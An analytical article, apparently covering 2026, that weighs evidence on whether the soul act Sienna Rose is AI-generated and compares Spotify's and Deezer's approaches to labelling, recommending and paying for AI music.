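Strict scoring explains only part of the result. Only 3% of the participants passed, well below the one in eight expected from guessing, so they must have leaned towards the wrong answers. For example, if 20% of people recognised each generated track, 75% recognised the human one, and the three answers were independent, 3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.75) would get all three right. People who assume that music is human-made unless something sounds wrong would produce a result like this.

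O'Brien obtained the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person got all three right, and 13 of the 30 individual answers (43%) were correct. This is slightly worse than guessing, but with so few answers the difference could be chance. Several people told him that one song was so obviously AI-generated that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real. The same suspicion may explain some of the failures in the larger survey.

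The survey helps explain how Sienna Rose's songs could reach millions of people without most of them noticing anything. It is less informative about the few who did notice, because they had heard soul songs, sometimes several, while the survey participants judged three rock samples.

A Brazilian experiment is a closer match. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli et al., 2025) analysed answers from 308 people who each heard four pairs of songs. Each pair had one song that a Suno user had shared on Reddit and one by an independent musician, taken from a collection that predates commercial music generators. Some pairs were random, and others matched songs that software had rated as very similar. Participants could name one song as AI-generated, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell".

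When people named one song, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. For similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the researchers counted only songs with lyrics. These percentages overstate how well people did, because they leave out the 43% of answers that named both songs or neither. With those included, only 34% of answers were correct.

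A direct comparison with similar music therefore seems to help. One X user quoted by the BBC made such a comparison by accident. Two days after the user started listening to Olivia Dean, Spotify recommended Sienna Rose, whose songs seemed similar but "more generic". It still took the user a few songs to conclude that Rose was AI.

Figueiredo and colleagues also found that people did better if they had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music services. Participants were more likely to mention the voice, the sound or the technical quality when they answered correctly. One complained that a singer seemed to use no vocal techniques, such as switching between chest and head voice, which resembles the BBC's complaint about the final choruses. So a musician's opinion of Sienna Rose's singing should carry more weight than a casual listener's, although none of the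 pairs in the study was soul music.

AI-generated soul may be hard for listeners to recognize as AI. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025), people rated clips, all of them AI-generated, from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). Soul averaged 3.60, the second-highest of 15 styles after swing, and dubstep was lowest at 2.54. The differences between styles were not statistically significant overall, though they were for the clips made with Suno. The clips had no vocals, so the study can't show whether a generated soul singer is equally convincing.

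In blind comparisons for *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners chose which of two songs sounded more realistic, and songs from some generators ranked above human-made ones. Knowing or believing something about a song's origin makes listeners' judgments even less reliable. Stammer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given false information about the origin of music described differences that did not exist. Comments about Sienna Rose made after the first news reports are therefore much weaker evidence than earlier ones.

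Even at 66% accuracy, a listener who calls a song AI-generated is right only about twice as often as wrong. Combining hundreds of such opinions doesn't help much if the listeners had read each other's posts. The posts mattered mainly because they led journalists to ask Deezer about the songs.

### The case for a real singer

The videos from the "siennarosely" accounts are the most direct evidence that Sienna Rose is a real woman. In one clip she says "I feel real", and iMusician described another in which she appears to sing acoustically, as well as supposed photos of her as a child. Earlier AI acts had offered less. The Velvet Sundown's Instagram page, for example, had still images that iMusician considered very clearly AI-generated.

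iMusician found errors in Sienna Rose's videos that a camera would not produce. In one video, a painting behind her changes, and in another, the writing on her jersey dress is nonsense. Her mouth often opens without forming the words of the song. TechRadar was suspicious of a clip that shows her on an unnamed podcast, opposite a host with a vacant expression and wandering eyes. Real people often lip-sync badly, but the changing painting is hard to explain unless the video was generated or heavily altered.

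Several TikTok users claimed that someone had made the videos by taking footage of real people and using AI to replace the person with Sienna Rose while keeping the movements and the room. One of them claimed to have found the woman in the original footage. iMusician did not verify these claims. If the claims are true, the videos would look mostly natural because a real woman made the movements, and showing an original beside its copy would be enough to prove the replacement.

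TechRadar also doubted the TikTok account because it had so few followers despite a video with millions of views. This is weak evidence of anything artificial, since a new account with one widely shared video would have similar numbers. iMusician dated Sienna Rose's first social media activity to two weeks before its article.

The late start raises the question of who ran the accounts. The uploader of the music had released dozens of songs without these videos, which seem to have appeared only after the press became interested. The uploader may have made them in response to the accusations, but a stranger could also have noticed that a famous name had no active accounts and used it to attract viewers. Fake videos from the uploader would be damaging, because a real singer could have filmed herself, but fakes made by a stranger would be no evidence against her.

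The BBC allowed for the possibility that "everyone has got it wrong". FBC News quoted it as suggesting that, in that case, Sienna Rose might be a singer who shuns publicity, or one using a pseudonym because of a dispute with her record company. The BBC also joked that she might be in witness protection. A wish for privacy would explain the missing concerts and interviews, and even the artificial portraits, but not why two detectors classified her recordings as AI-generated. It also fits badly with videos in which she shows her face and talks about going on tour.

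### Three hypotheses

Sienna Rose could be wholly generated, with software producing the voice, the music and the woman in the pictures. RouteNote pointed out that even then, someone would still run the account, choose the songs and perhaps write the lyrics. She could also be a real person who releases generated music under her own name or a stage name. Or she could be a recording artist who sings the songs herself, with people playing the instruments.

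The table shows how well each hypothesis fits the evidence.

| Evidence | Wholly generated act | Real person with generated music | Human recording artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from Deezer and Pex | Fits well | Fits well | Needs the same error in both detectors |
| About 4.6 tracks a week | Fits well | Fits well | Needs a large backlog |
| Different women in the pictures | Fits well | Needs false pictures or a mix-up of artists | Needs false pictures or a mix-up of artists |
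| No verified singer by September 2026 | Fits well | Possible if she avoids publicity | Possible if she avoids publicity |
| Videos of a woman who says she is real | Needs generated video or an impostor | Fits if the videos are genuine | Fits if the videos are genuine |

The audio tests are strong evidence against a human recording artist, but they cannot distinguish a wholly generated act from a real person releasing generated music, because a generated song sounds the same whoever releases it. The release rate has the same limitation. The pictures are the best evidence that the whole act is generated, but this evidence depends on Consequence being right that one account released all the albums, so the conclusion is much less secure than the one about the audio.

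Genuine videos of Sienna Rose would make it more likely that she is a real person. They would support the idea that she is the voice on a recording only if they showed her singing without the finished track, since a real person could lip-sync to a generated song.

A real woman could also be singing over instruments generated with Suno. Deezer's published method nearly always flags such songs, and Pex's detector might do the same. The changing pictures don't rule this out, since the uploader could have hired a singer and invented the face. The record-company study that Houghton described in December treats Sienna Rose as a well-known AI act, but that description could fit either a generated voice or a real voice over generated music.

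If Sienna Rose is a real singer, she could show that the voice is hers without giving up her privacy. She could send a journalist the unedited vocal recordings for "Into the Blue", including the failed takes, and then sing part of the song over a live phone call.

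## How Spotify handled the same songs

In January 2026, Spotify had no label for AI-generated music. Listeners who opened "Into the Blue" there saw portraits of a young singer, a count of her monthly listeners and a flattering biography that did not mention AI. According to The Star, the TikTok user Mikee Gonzales complained that "Spotify should label them as AI".

Spotify had chosen not to label AI-generated music. GBH (2025) had reported the previous August that Spotify, unlike YouTube, Meta and TikTok, was taking no steps to label AI content. The Irish Times (2026) contrasted Deezer's "hardline approach" with Spotify's lighter one. Spotify treated AI tracks like any others if they followed its rules, and had intervened mainly over deepfakes and copyright.

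### The Viral 50 and the recommendations

Spotify does not publish an exact formula for the Viral 50, the chart where Stereogum found the three Sienna Rose songs. As far as outsiders know, software compiles the list from each song's shares, first-time listeners and recent growth in plays, and staff do not pick the entries.

The three entries are evidence that interest in the songs was growing quickly, but not that anyone at Spotify had chosen them or checked who was singing. Selena Gomez's post can explain only part of that growth, because it used just one of the three songs and an X user was already complaining about all three the next day. According to an opinion column carried by ArcaMax, six of Spotify's top 50 trending songs in the US were fully AI-generated by late January, so Sienna Rose's were probably not the only ones on the list.

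Spotify also offers the chart as a playlist, so a song that enters it gets more plays. If Spotify's software recommended the songs, the resulting plays and new listeners would have helped them enter the chart.

The evidence that Spotify did recommend the songs is anecdotal, such as the two posts by people who were listening to Olivia Dean when Sienna Rose came on. Spotify doesn't publish how often it recommends a song, and people who enjoyed the recommendation had little reason to post about it. Similar complaints appear in *Spotify won’t penalise AI songs as they take over playlists*, a Trusted Reviews article. One Reddit user counted seven AI songs among the 30 in Discover Weekly, a playlist that Spotify's software compiles for each listener. Such counts depend on listeners recognising AI music, which they usually do poorly. Still, the two Olivia Dean stories are believable, because the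 music is similar and Spotify's rules didn't prevent the recommendation.

### The rules in force in January

Spotify had set out those rules a few months earlier. According to Moderelli (2025), in *Spotify Targets AI “Slop” and Embraces AI Music in New Policy*, Spotify executives Charlie Hellman and Sam Duboff presented them at a press conference, and the company published the details on 25 September 2025. The first of the 45 Sienna Rose tracks counted by the BBC appeared three days later.

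In its announcement, Spotify allowed AI music and left creative decisions to artists. It restricted impersonation and spam, and promised a way to disclose AI use.

Spotify promised to do more to stop people from delivering music to another artist's profile. Its impersonation rule allows a copy of a singer's voice only with that singer's permission. The rule would have covered Haven's 2025 song with the copy of Jorja Smith's voice, but it doesn't cover an invented singer who copies nobody. The reports on Sienna Rose compare her with several singers but don't accuse her of cloning any of them.

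The spam rule relied on a new filter that would tag tracks from uploaders who used spam tactics and stop recommending them. Spotify's examples of these tactics were mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to appear in search results and artificially short tracks. It gave no threshold for a mass upload, and although forty-five tracks in ten weeks is a lot for a singer, spammers upload far more. Spotify also planned to introduce the filter "conservatively", to avoid penalising the wrong uploaders.

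Disclosure on Spotify was voluntary. The company said it would display AI credits showing whether AI contributed to a track's vocals, instruments or post-production. Record companies and distributors would supply the information in a format developed through DDEX, an organisation that sets standards for the data music companies exchange. Spotify promised not to demote tracks for disclosing AI use, and it announced no penalty for leaving out the credit.

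AI Credits may not have been available when "Into the Blue" came out. In August 2026, Spotify listed them among the features it had introduced that year. The uploader could presumably have added a credit later, but no report mentions one on any Sienna Rose song. In January, then, an uploader could present a generated singer as human without disclosing the use of AI and still comply with the published rules.

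### "Promote or penalise"

The Star reported that when the BBC asked Spotify about Sienna Rose, a spokesperson said that there isn't always "a simple line" between music made with and without AI, and that Spotify does not "promote or penalise" tracks for using AI.

Spotify also gave this sentence to Trusted Reviews for *Spotify won’t penalise AI songs as they take over playlists*, an undated article that refers to the new rules as coming from "back in September". The September announcement had ended with a longer version, in which Spotify wrote that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it". At the press conference, Hellman, the head of music product, said, "We're not here to punish artists for using AI authentically and responsibly," according to Hot Press, an Irish music magazine.

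In this context, "promote" most naturally means giving a track an advantage because it is AI-generated. Spotify promised equal treatment, so it could recommend a Sienna Rose song to an Olivia Dean fan without breaking that promise. A casual reader could easily have misread the statement to mean that Spotify kept AI music out of its recommendations.

### What the songs earned

In its retelling of the BBC's report, Eastern Eye gave an estimate of about £2,000 a week in royalties for all of Sienna Rose's music. It is unclear whether this includes services other than Spotify. Royalties go to the rights holder, and a record company or distributor may keep a share, so the person behind the account could have received much less. IT-Online, a South African technology site, changed the estimate to "upwards of $2 000 per week from downloads", although the plays were streams.

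The estimate was soon out of date. "Into the Blue" had passed five million plays when the BBC published its report on 17 January. It had passed 12 million by 6 March, according to *Is pop star Sienna Rose really a singer?* (Morris, 2026), a gain of about a million plays a week. At the rate calculated earlier from another AI act's income, a little over a quarter of a penny per play, the song would have earned about £2,800 a week over those seven weeks, and about £33,000 from all 12 million plays. The weekly income had presumably fallen far by September, when the profile had about an eighth of its peak audience.

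Houghton (2026) wrote in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Spotify still pays standard royalties on legitimate plays of AI-generated music, while the streaming service Tidal pays nothing for music that is entirely AI-generated.

Critics count such payments as losses to musicians. A group called SlopTracker claims that 49 AI music uploaders have cost real musicians about $2.5 million (Tubefilter, 2026). The claim depends on the assumption that people would otherwise have played music by humans for just as long. That seems roughly right for someone who leaves a soul playlist running in the background, but less so for someone who looked up Sienna Rose because of the news.

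### The AI Persona badge

Spotify's first new measure after January was Verified by Spotify, a badge introduced in April 2026 for artists it considers real people who present themselves authentically. The Star's *Spotify rolls out badge to distinguish human artists from AI* (2026) reported that every artist page, verified or not, would also get a section on career highlights, release patterns and live performances. If the section works as described, Sienna Rose's page should have shown many releases and no concerts, two of the things that made the BBC suspicious.

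Listeners can't conclude much from a missing verified badge about whether an act is AI-generated. Spotify had verified more than 300,000 artists by October, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), but many real musicians remain unverified.

On 11 August, Spotify announced the AI Persona badge, which warns listeners that the performer shown on a profile may be an AI creation. Artists could declare themselves AI Personas from that day, but Spotify said it "won't rely on self-disclosure alone". Its reviewers would also judge whether the name and pictures on a profile appeared to represent a photorealistic AI-generated identity.

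The reviewers would start with artists above an undisclosed audience size, which Spotify chose so that the badges would cover "the vast majority" of the profiles people visit. An artist who receives the badge after a review gets a notice and can accept the description or appeal. Deezer, by contrast, told one musician to go through his distributor. Spotify also planned to let listeners report profiles later.

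From mid-September, the badge was to appear on the artist's profile, in search results and beside songs in playlists. Listeners can tap it to see whether the artist declared the AI identity or Spotify determined it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Spotify's help pages describe two versions of the badge, depending on how the disclosure was made. Houghton gives their names as "AI Persona" and "Likely AI Persona". The second is presumably for profiles that Spotify identified itself.

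The badge also affects recommendations. By default, Spotify leaves AI Personas out of editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations, though listeners who follow one may still hear its songs there. For those acts, this ended the equal treatment that Spotify had promised in September 2025 and again in January. Deezer was already applying a similar rule to flagged tracks before the Sienna Rose case.

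Spotify and Deezer were still judging different things. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes Spotify as saying its badge is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". Deezer judges the audio. If software produced both Sienna Rose's songs and the woman in the pictures, both services should label her. If she is a real woman who releases generated songs under her own face, Deezer should label the albums, but Spotify would have no reason to apply its badge. A human singer who used generated portraits to hide her identity could get Spotify's badge without triggering a flag on Deezer.

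### Whether Sienna Rose received the badge

Sienna Rose looks like an obvious candidate. Her realistic portraits convinced many people, and the woman in the videos said she was real. She still had about 438,000 monthly listeners in September, which should put her above any threshold meant to cover most of the profiles people visit.

The reports on the leaked study suggest, but do not prove, that she had no badge in early December. The summary of Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, lists Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue among AI artists "not labelled on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube". This would mean she had no label on any of the five services, but Deezer had said in January that it had tagged most of her albums. The summary therefore probably condenses a longer list in which different artists lacked labels on different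 services.

Houghton reported that labels were inconsistent but did not say which services had left them off Sienna Rose's music. Anadolu Ajansı describes Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue as "AI Persona" profiles, which is Spotify's term, but the agency may have used it for AI acts in general.

By October, Spotify had put the badge on thousands of profiles, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). If Sienna Rose's profile was not among them, the account's owner may have appealed, the videos may have persuaded a reviewer that she exists, or Spotify may not have reached her profile. Anyone with a Spotify account could check whether her profile has the badge now, but not whether it had one in September.

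### Spotify's reply to the leaked study

When the Guardian asked Spotify about unlabelled AI acts in December, the company said it was working to make its service more transparent and did not promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists, Houghton reported. It added that it labels AI personas only when listeners might mistake them for humans. But some of the acts the Guardian had asked about presented themselves as human musicians and still had no label when the newspaper published its article.

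In January, Spotify had said that it neither promoted nor penalised AI tracks. Both statements use the word "promote", but its meaning seems to have changed. In January it meant giving AI music a special advantage, while the December statement suggests that Spotify does not recommend AI music at all. Much of the difference reflects a real change of policy, because Spotify stopped recommending AI Personas by default between the two statements.

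The December claim still goes further than the published rules. Spotify excludes badged profiles and music that it classifies as spam or slop (low-effort content produced in bulk). Generated songs that a real person releases openly fall into neither group, so Spotify could presumably still recommend them. However, Houghton paraphrased Spotify's reply, and the original wording may have been narrower.

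The claim is weakest for acts that should have the badge but don't, because the default exclusion applies to profiles Spotify has identified. Spotify could still have kept their songs out of recommendations with its spam and slop filter. In its October statement, quoted by Stereogum, the company said the filter combines upload patterns, listeners' reactions, track data and "multiple third-party AI detection tools". But popular songs such as "Into the Blue", which millions of people had played, would probably do well on some of these signals. EconoTimes reported that Spotify had adjusted its system after studying tracks that people ignored, rejected or skipped.

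Spotify uses AI detectors, but unlike Deezer it combines their results with other signals to decide what to recommend. It has not announced any notice for listeners based on a detector's result.

Sienna Rose's place in the Viral 50 doesn't contradict the December claim, which described Spotify's policy 11 months later. But it does show a gap in that policy. The August announcement covered editorial and algorithmic recommendations but did not mention charts, so an AI Persona could apparently still enter the Viral 50 and gain listeners from it. Spotify shows the badge in playlists, so it should at least appear beside the song.

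### The 75 million removed tracks

In its reply to the Guardian, Spotify also pointed to its removal of 75 million "spammy tracks". Spotify first gave that number in the September 2025 announcement, saying it had removed that many "in the past 12 months alone", so Houghton's date of October 2026 for the removal is at least a year too late.

In July, TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) changed the date of the removals to "2025 alone" and called all the tracks AI-generated. The original announcement had not described them all that way, and Spotify's list of spam tactics includes duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people can produce without AI. Tubefilter was more careful about the date in August, when it wrote of "a 12-month period".

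Spotify repeated the figure of 75 million removed tracks in its statement of 20 October 2026. The next day, the headline *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) presented it as a new removal. EconoTimes compared the two announcements and noted that the October one did not specify a period. The figure was probably the old one, because it would be a coincidence if Spotify had removed another 75 million tracks in the second year. The new figure in October was the 50 million tracks that Spotify had excluded from recommendations in 2026, many of which people can still find and play.

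If the 75 million is the old figure, it covers the 12 months to about 25 September 2025. Most of Sienna Rose's catalogue appeared just after that, so the figure would not show how Spotify treated her music.

### The arguments for each approach

Spotify's main argument against a simple AI label is that AI use is "a spectrum, not a binary". A musician may use AI for a backing vocal, the final mix or the whole song, and a single label would not distinguish between them. Tests of Deezer's published method support this, since the detector gave nearly the same result for a human voice over generated instruments as for a fully generated song. A credit could show that the instruments were generated and the voice was not, but nobody knows whether that is true of "Into the Blue".

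Spotify also argued that disclosure needs an industry standard, so that listeners see the same information on every service. Its announcement named 19 partners, mostly distributors. With a common standard, an uploader would describe a track once, and Spotify, Deezer and other services would all show that description. This would prevent the kind of inconsistency the leaked study found, at least when uploaders tell the truth.

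Critics reply that the uploaders who matter most won't disclose their use of AI. In *Label The Slop*, published in June 2026, Ingham, founder of the trade publication Music Business Worldwide, called voluntary credits "an honesty box" that people with something to hide would ignore. He had identified a song in a clothes shop as the work of Sunlashed, an act that Deezer had labelled as AI-generated but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music had not. Commenting on the leaked study, Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told the Guardian that enforcement relies too heavily on uploaders' own disclosures.

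Distributors also have a reason not to insist on disclosure. Ingham points out that a distributor that marked its customers' songs as AI-generated could lose those customers to a competitor. He cites a study by the company SIQA, which found that the distributor DistroKid had delivered 75.8% of 1,551 leading AI tracks. DistroKid is also one of Spotify's 19 partners for the credits. Water & Music's *Who’s responsible for labeling AI music?* argues that a struggle for control underlies the dispute over who should do the labelling.

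Listeners may miss even an accurate credit. According to Houghton, they have to open a song's details in the mobile app to find it. Ingham would prefer a mark on the track itself, like the one Spotify uses for explicit lyrics.

Some uploaders do disclose their use of AI, and Spotify reported in August that it was receiving tens of thousands of AI credits a day. Deezer counted 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day at the June peak, but a credit can record a small amount of AI help, so the two numbers don't show what share of generated songs had a credit. Voluntary credits also don't address the critics' concern about people who pass an act off as human, a point Spotify effectively accepted when it decided to review profiles itself. The badge gives such people even less reason to be honest, because an artist who declares an AI identity loses recommendations they could have kept unless Spotify noticed.

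Ingham suspects that Spotify has a commercial motive for its reluctance to label AI music. He cites two experiments by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, in which people felt less emotional impact from instrumental music marked "Composer: AI" than from the same music marked "Composer: Human", and a finding by economists in Kiel and Hamburg that people would pay less for music once they knew it was AI-made. Labels might therefore reduce listening, which would be bad for a streaming service. The experiments are good evidence that labels affect listeners, but they don't show why Spotify avoided labels. About three months after Ingham's article, Spotify began to leave AI Personas out of its recommendations by default, which probably reduces those acts' plays more than a label would.

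In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) criticised Spotify from the other side, objecting that the AI Persona badge turns information for listeners into a decision about who gets an audience. He argued that streaming services can already act against spam and bad music, so a ban on recommending AI artists protects a class of producers rather than listeners' tastes. The same objection applies to Deezer. It has some force here, since many people evidently liked "Into the Blue" before they read anything about how it was made. It has less force against a label alone, which would leave the choice to the listener.

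In a case like Sienna Rose's, Deezer's approach has the advantage of not depending on the uploader's honesty. But it describes the music less precisely than credits do, and it may wrongly flag a human artist. Credits supplied by uploaders would suit the larger group of musicians who use AI for part of their work and have no reason to hide it. A service could also display an uploader's credit and check it with a detector.

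### "Into the Blue" on both services

The table follows the song through 2026. Deezer's main rules stayed the same, while Spotify's changed in August.

| | Deezer, 2026 | Spotify, January 2026 | Spotify, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Most of her albums had one by early 2026; unknown for this song | None | Unknown whether her profile has the AI Persona badge |
| Recommendation | None if Deezer flagged the song; flag unknown | Allowed; a few listeners reported hearing her this way | Excluded by default if her profile has the badge; otherwise unknown |
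| Charts | Unknown | In the American Viral 50 | Place unknown; no announced ban on AI Personas |
| Payment | Presumably for genuine plays; amount unknown | Royalties; about £2,000 a week estimated for all her music, possibly including other services | Standard royalties on legitimate plays, as of October; amount unknown |
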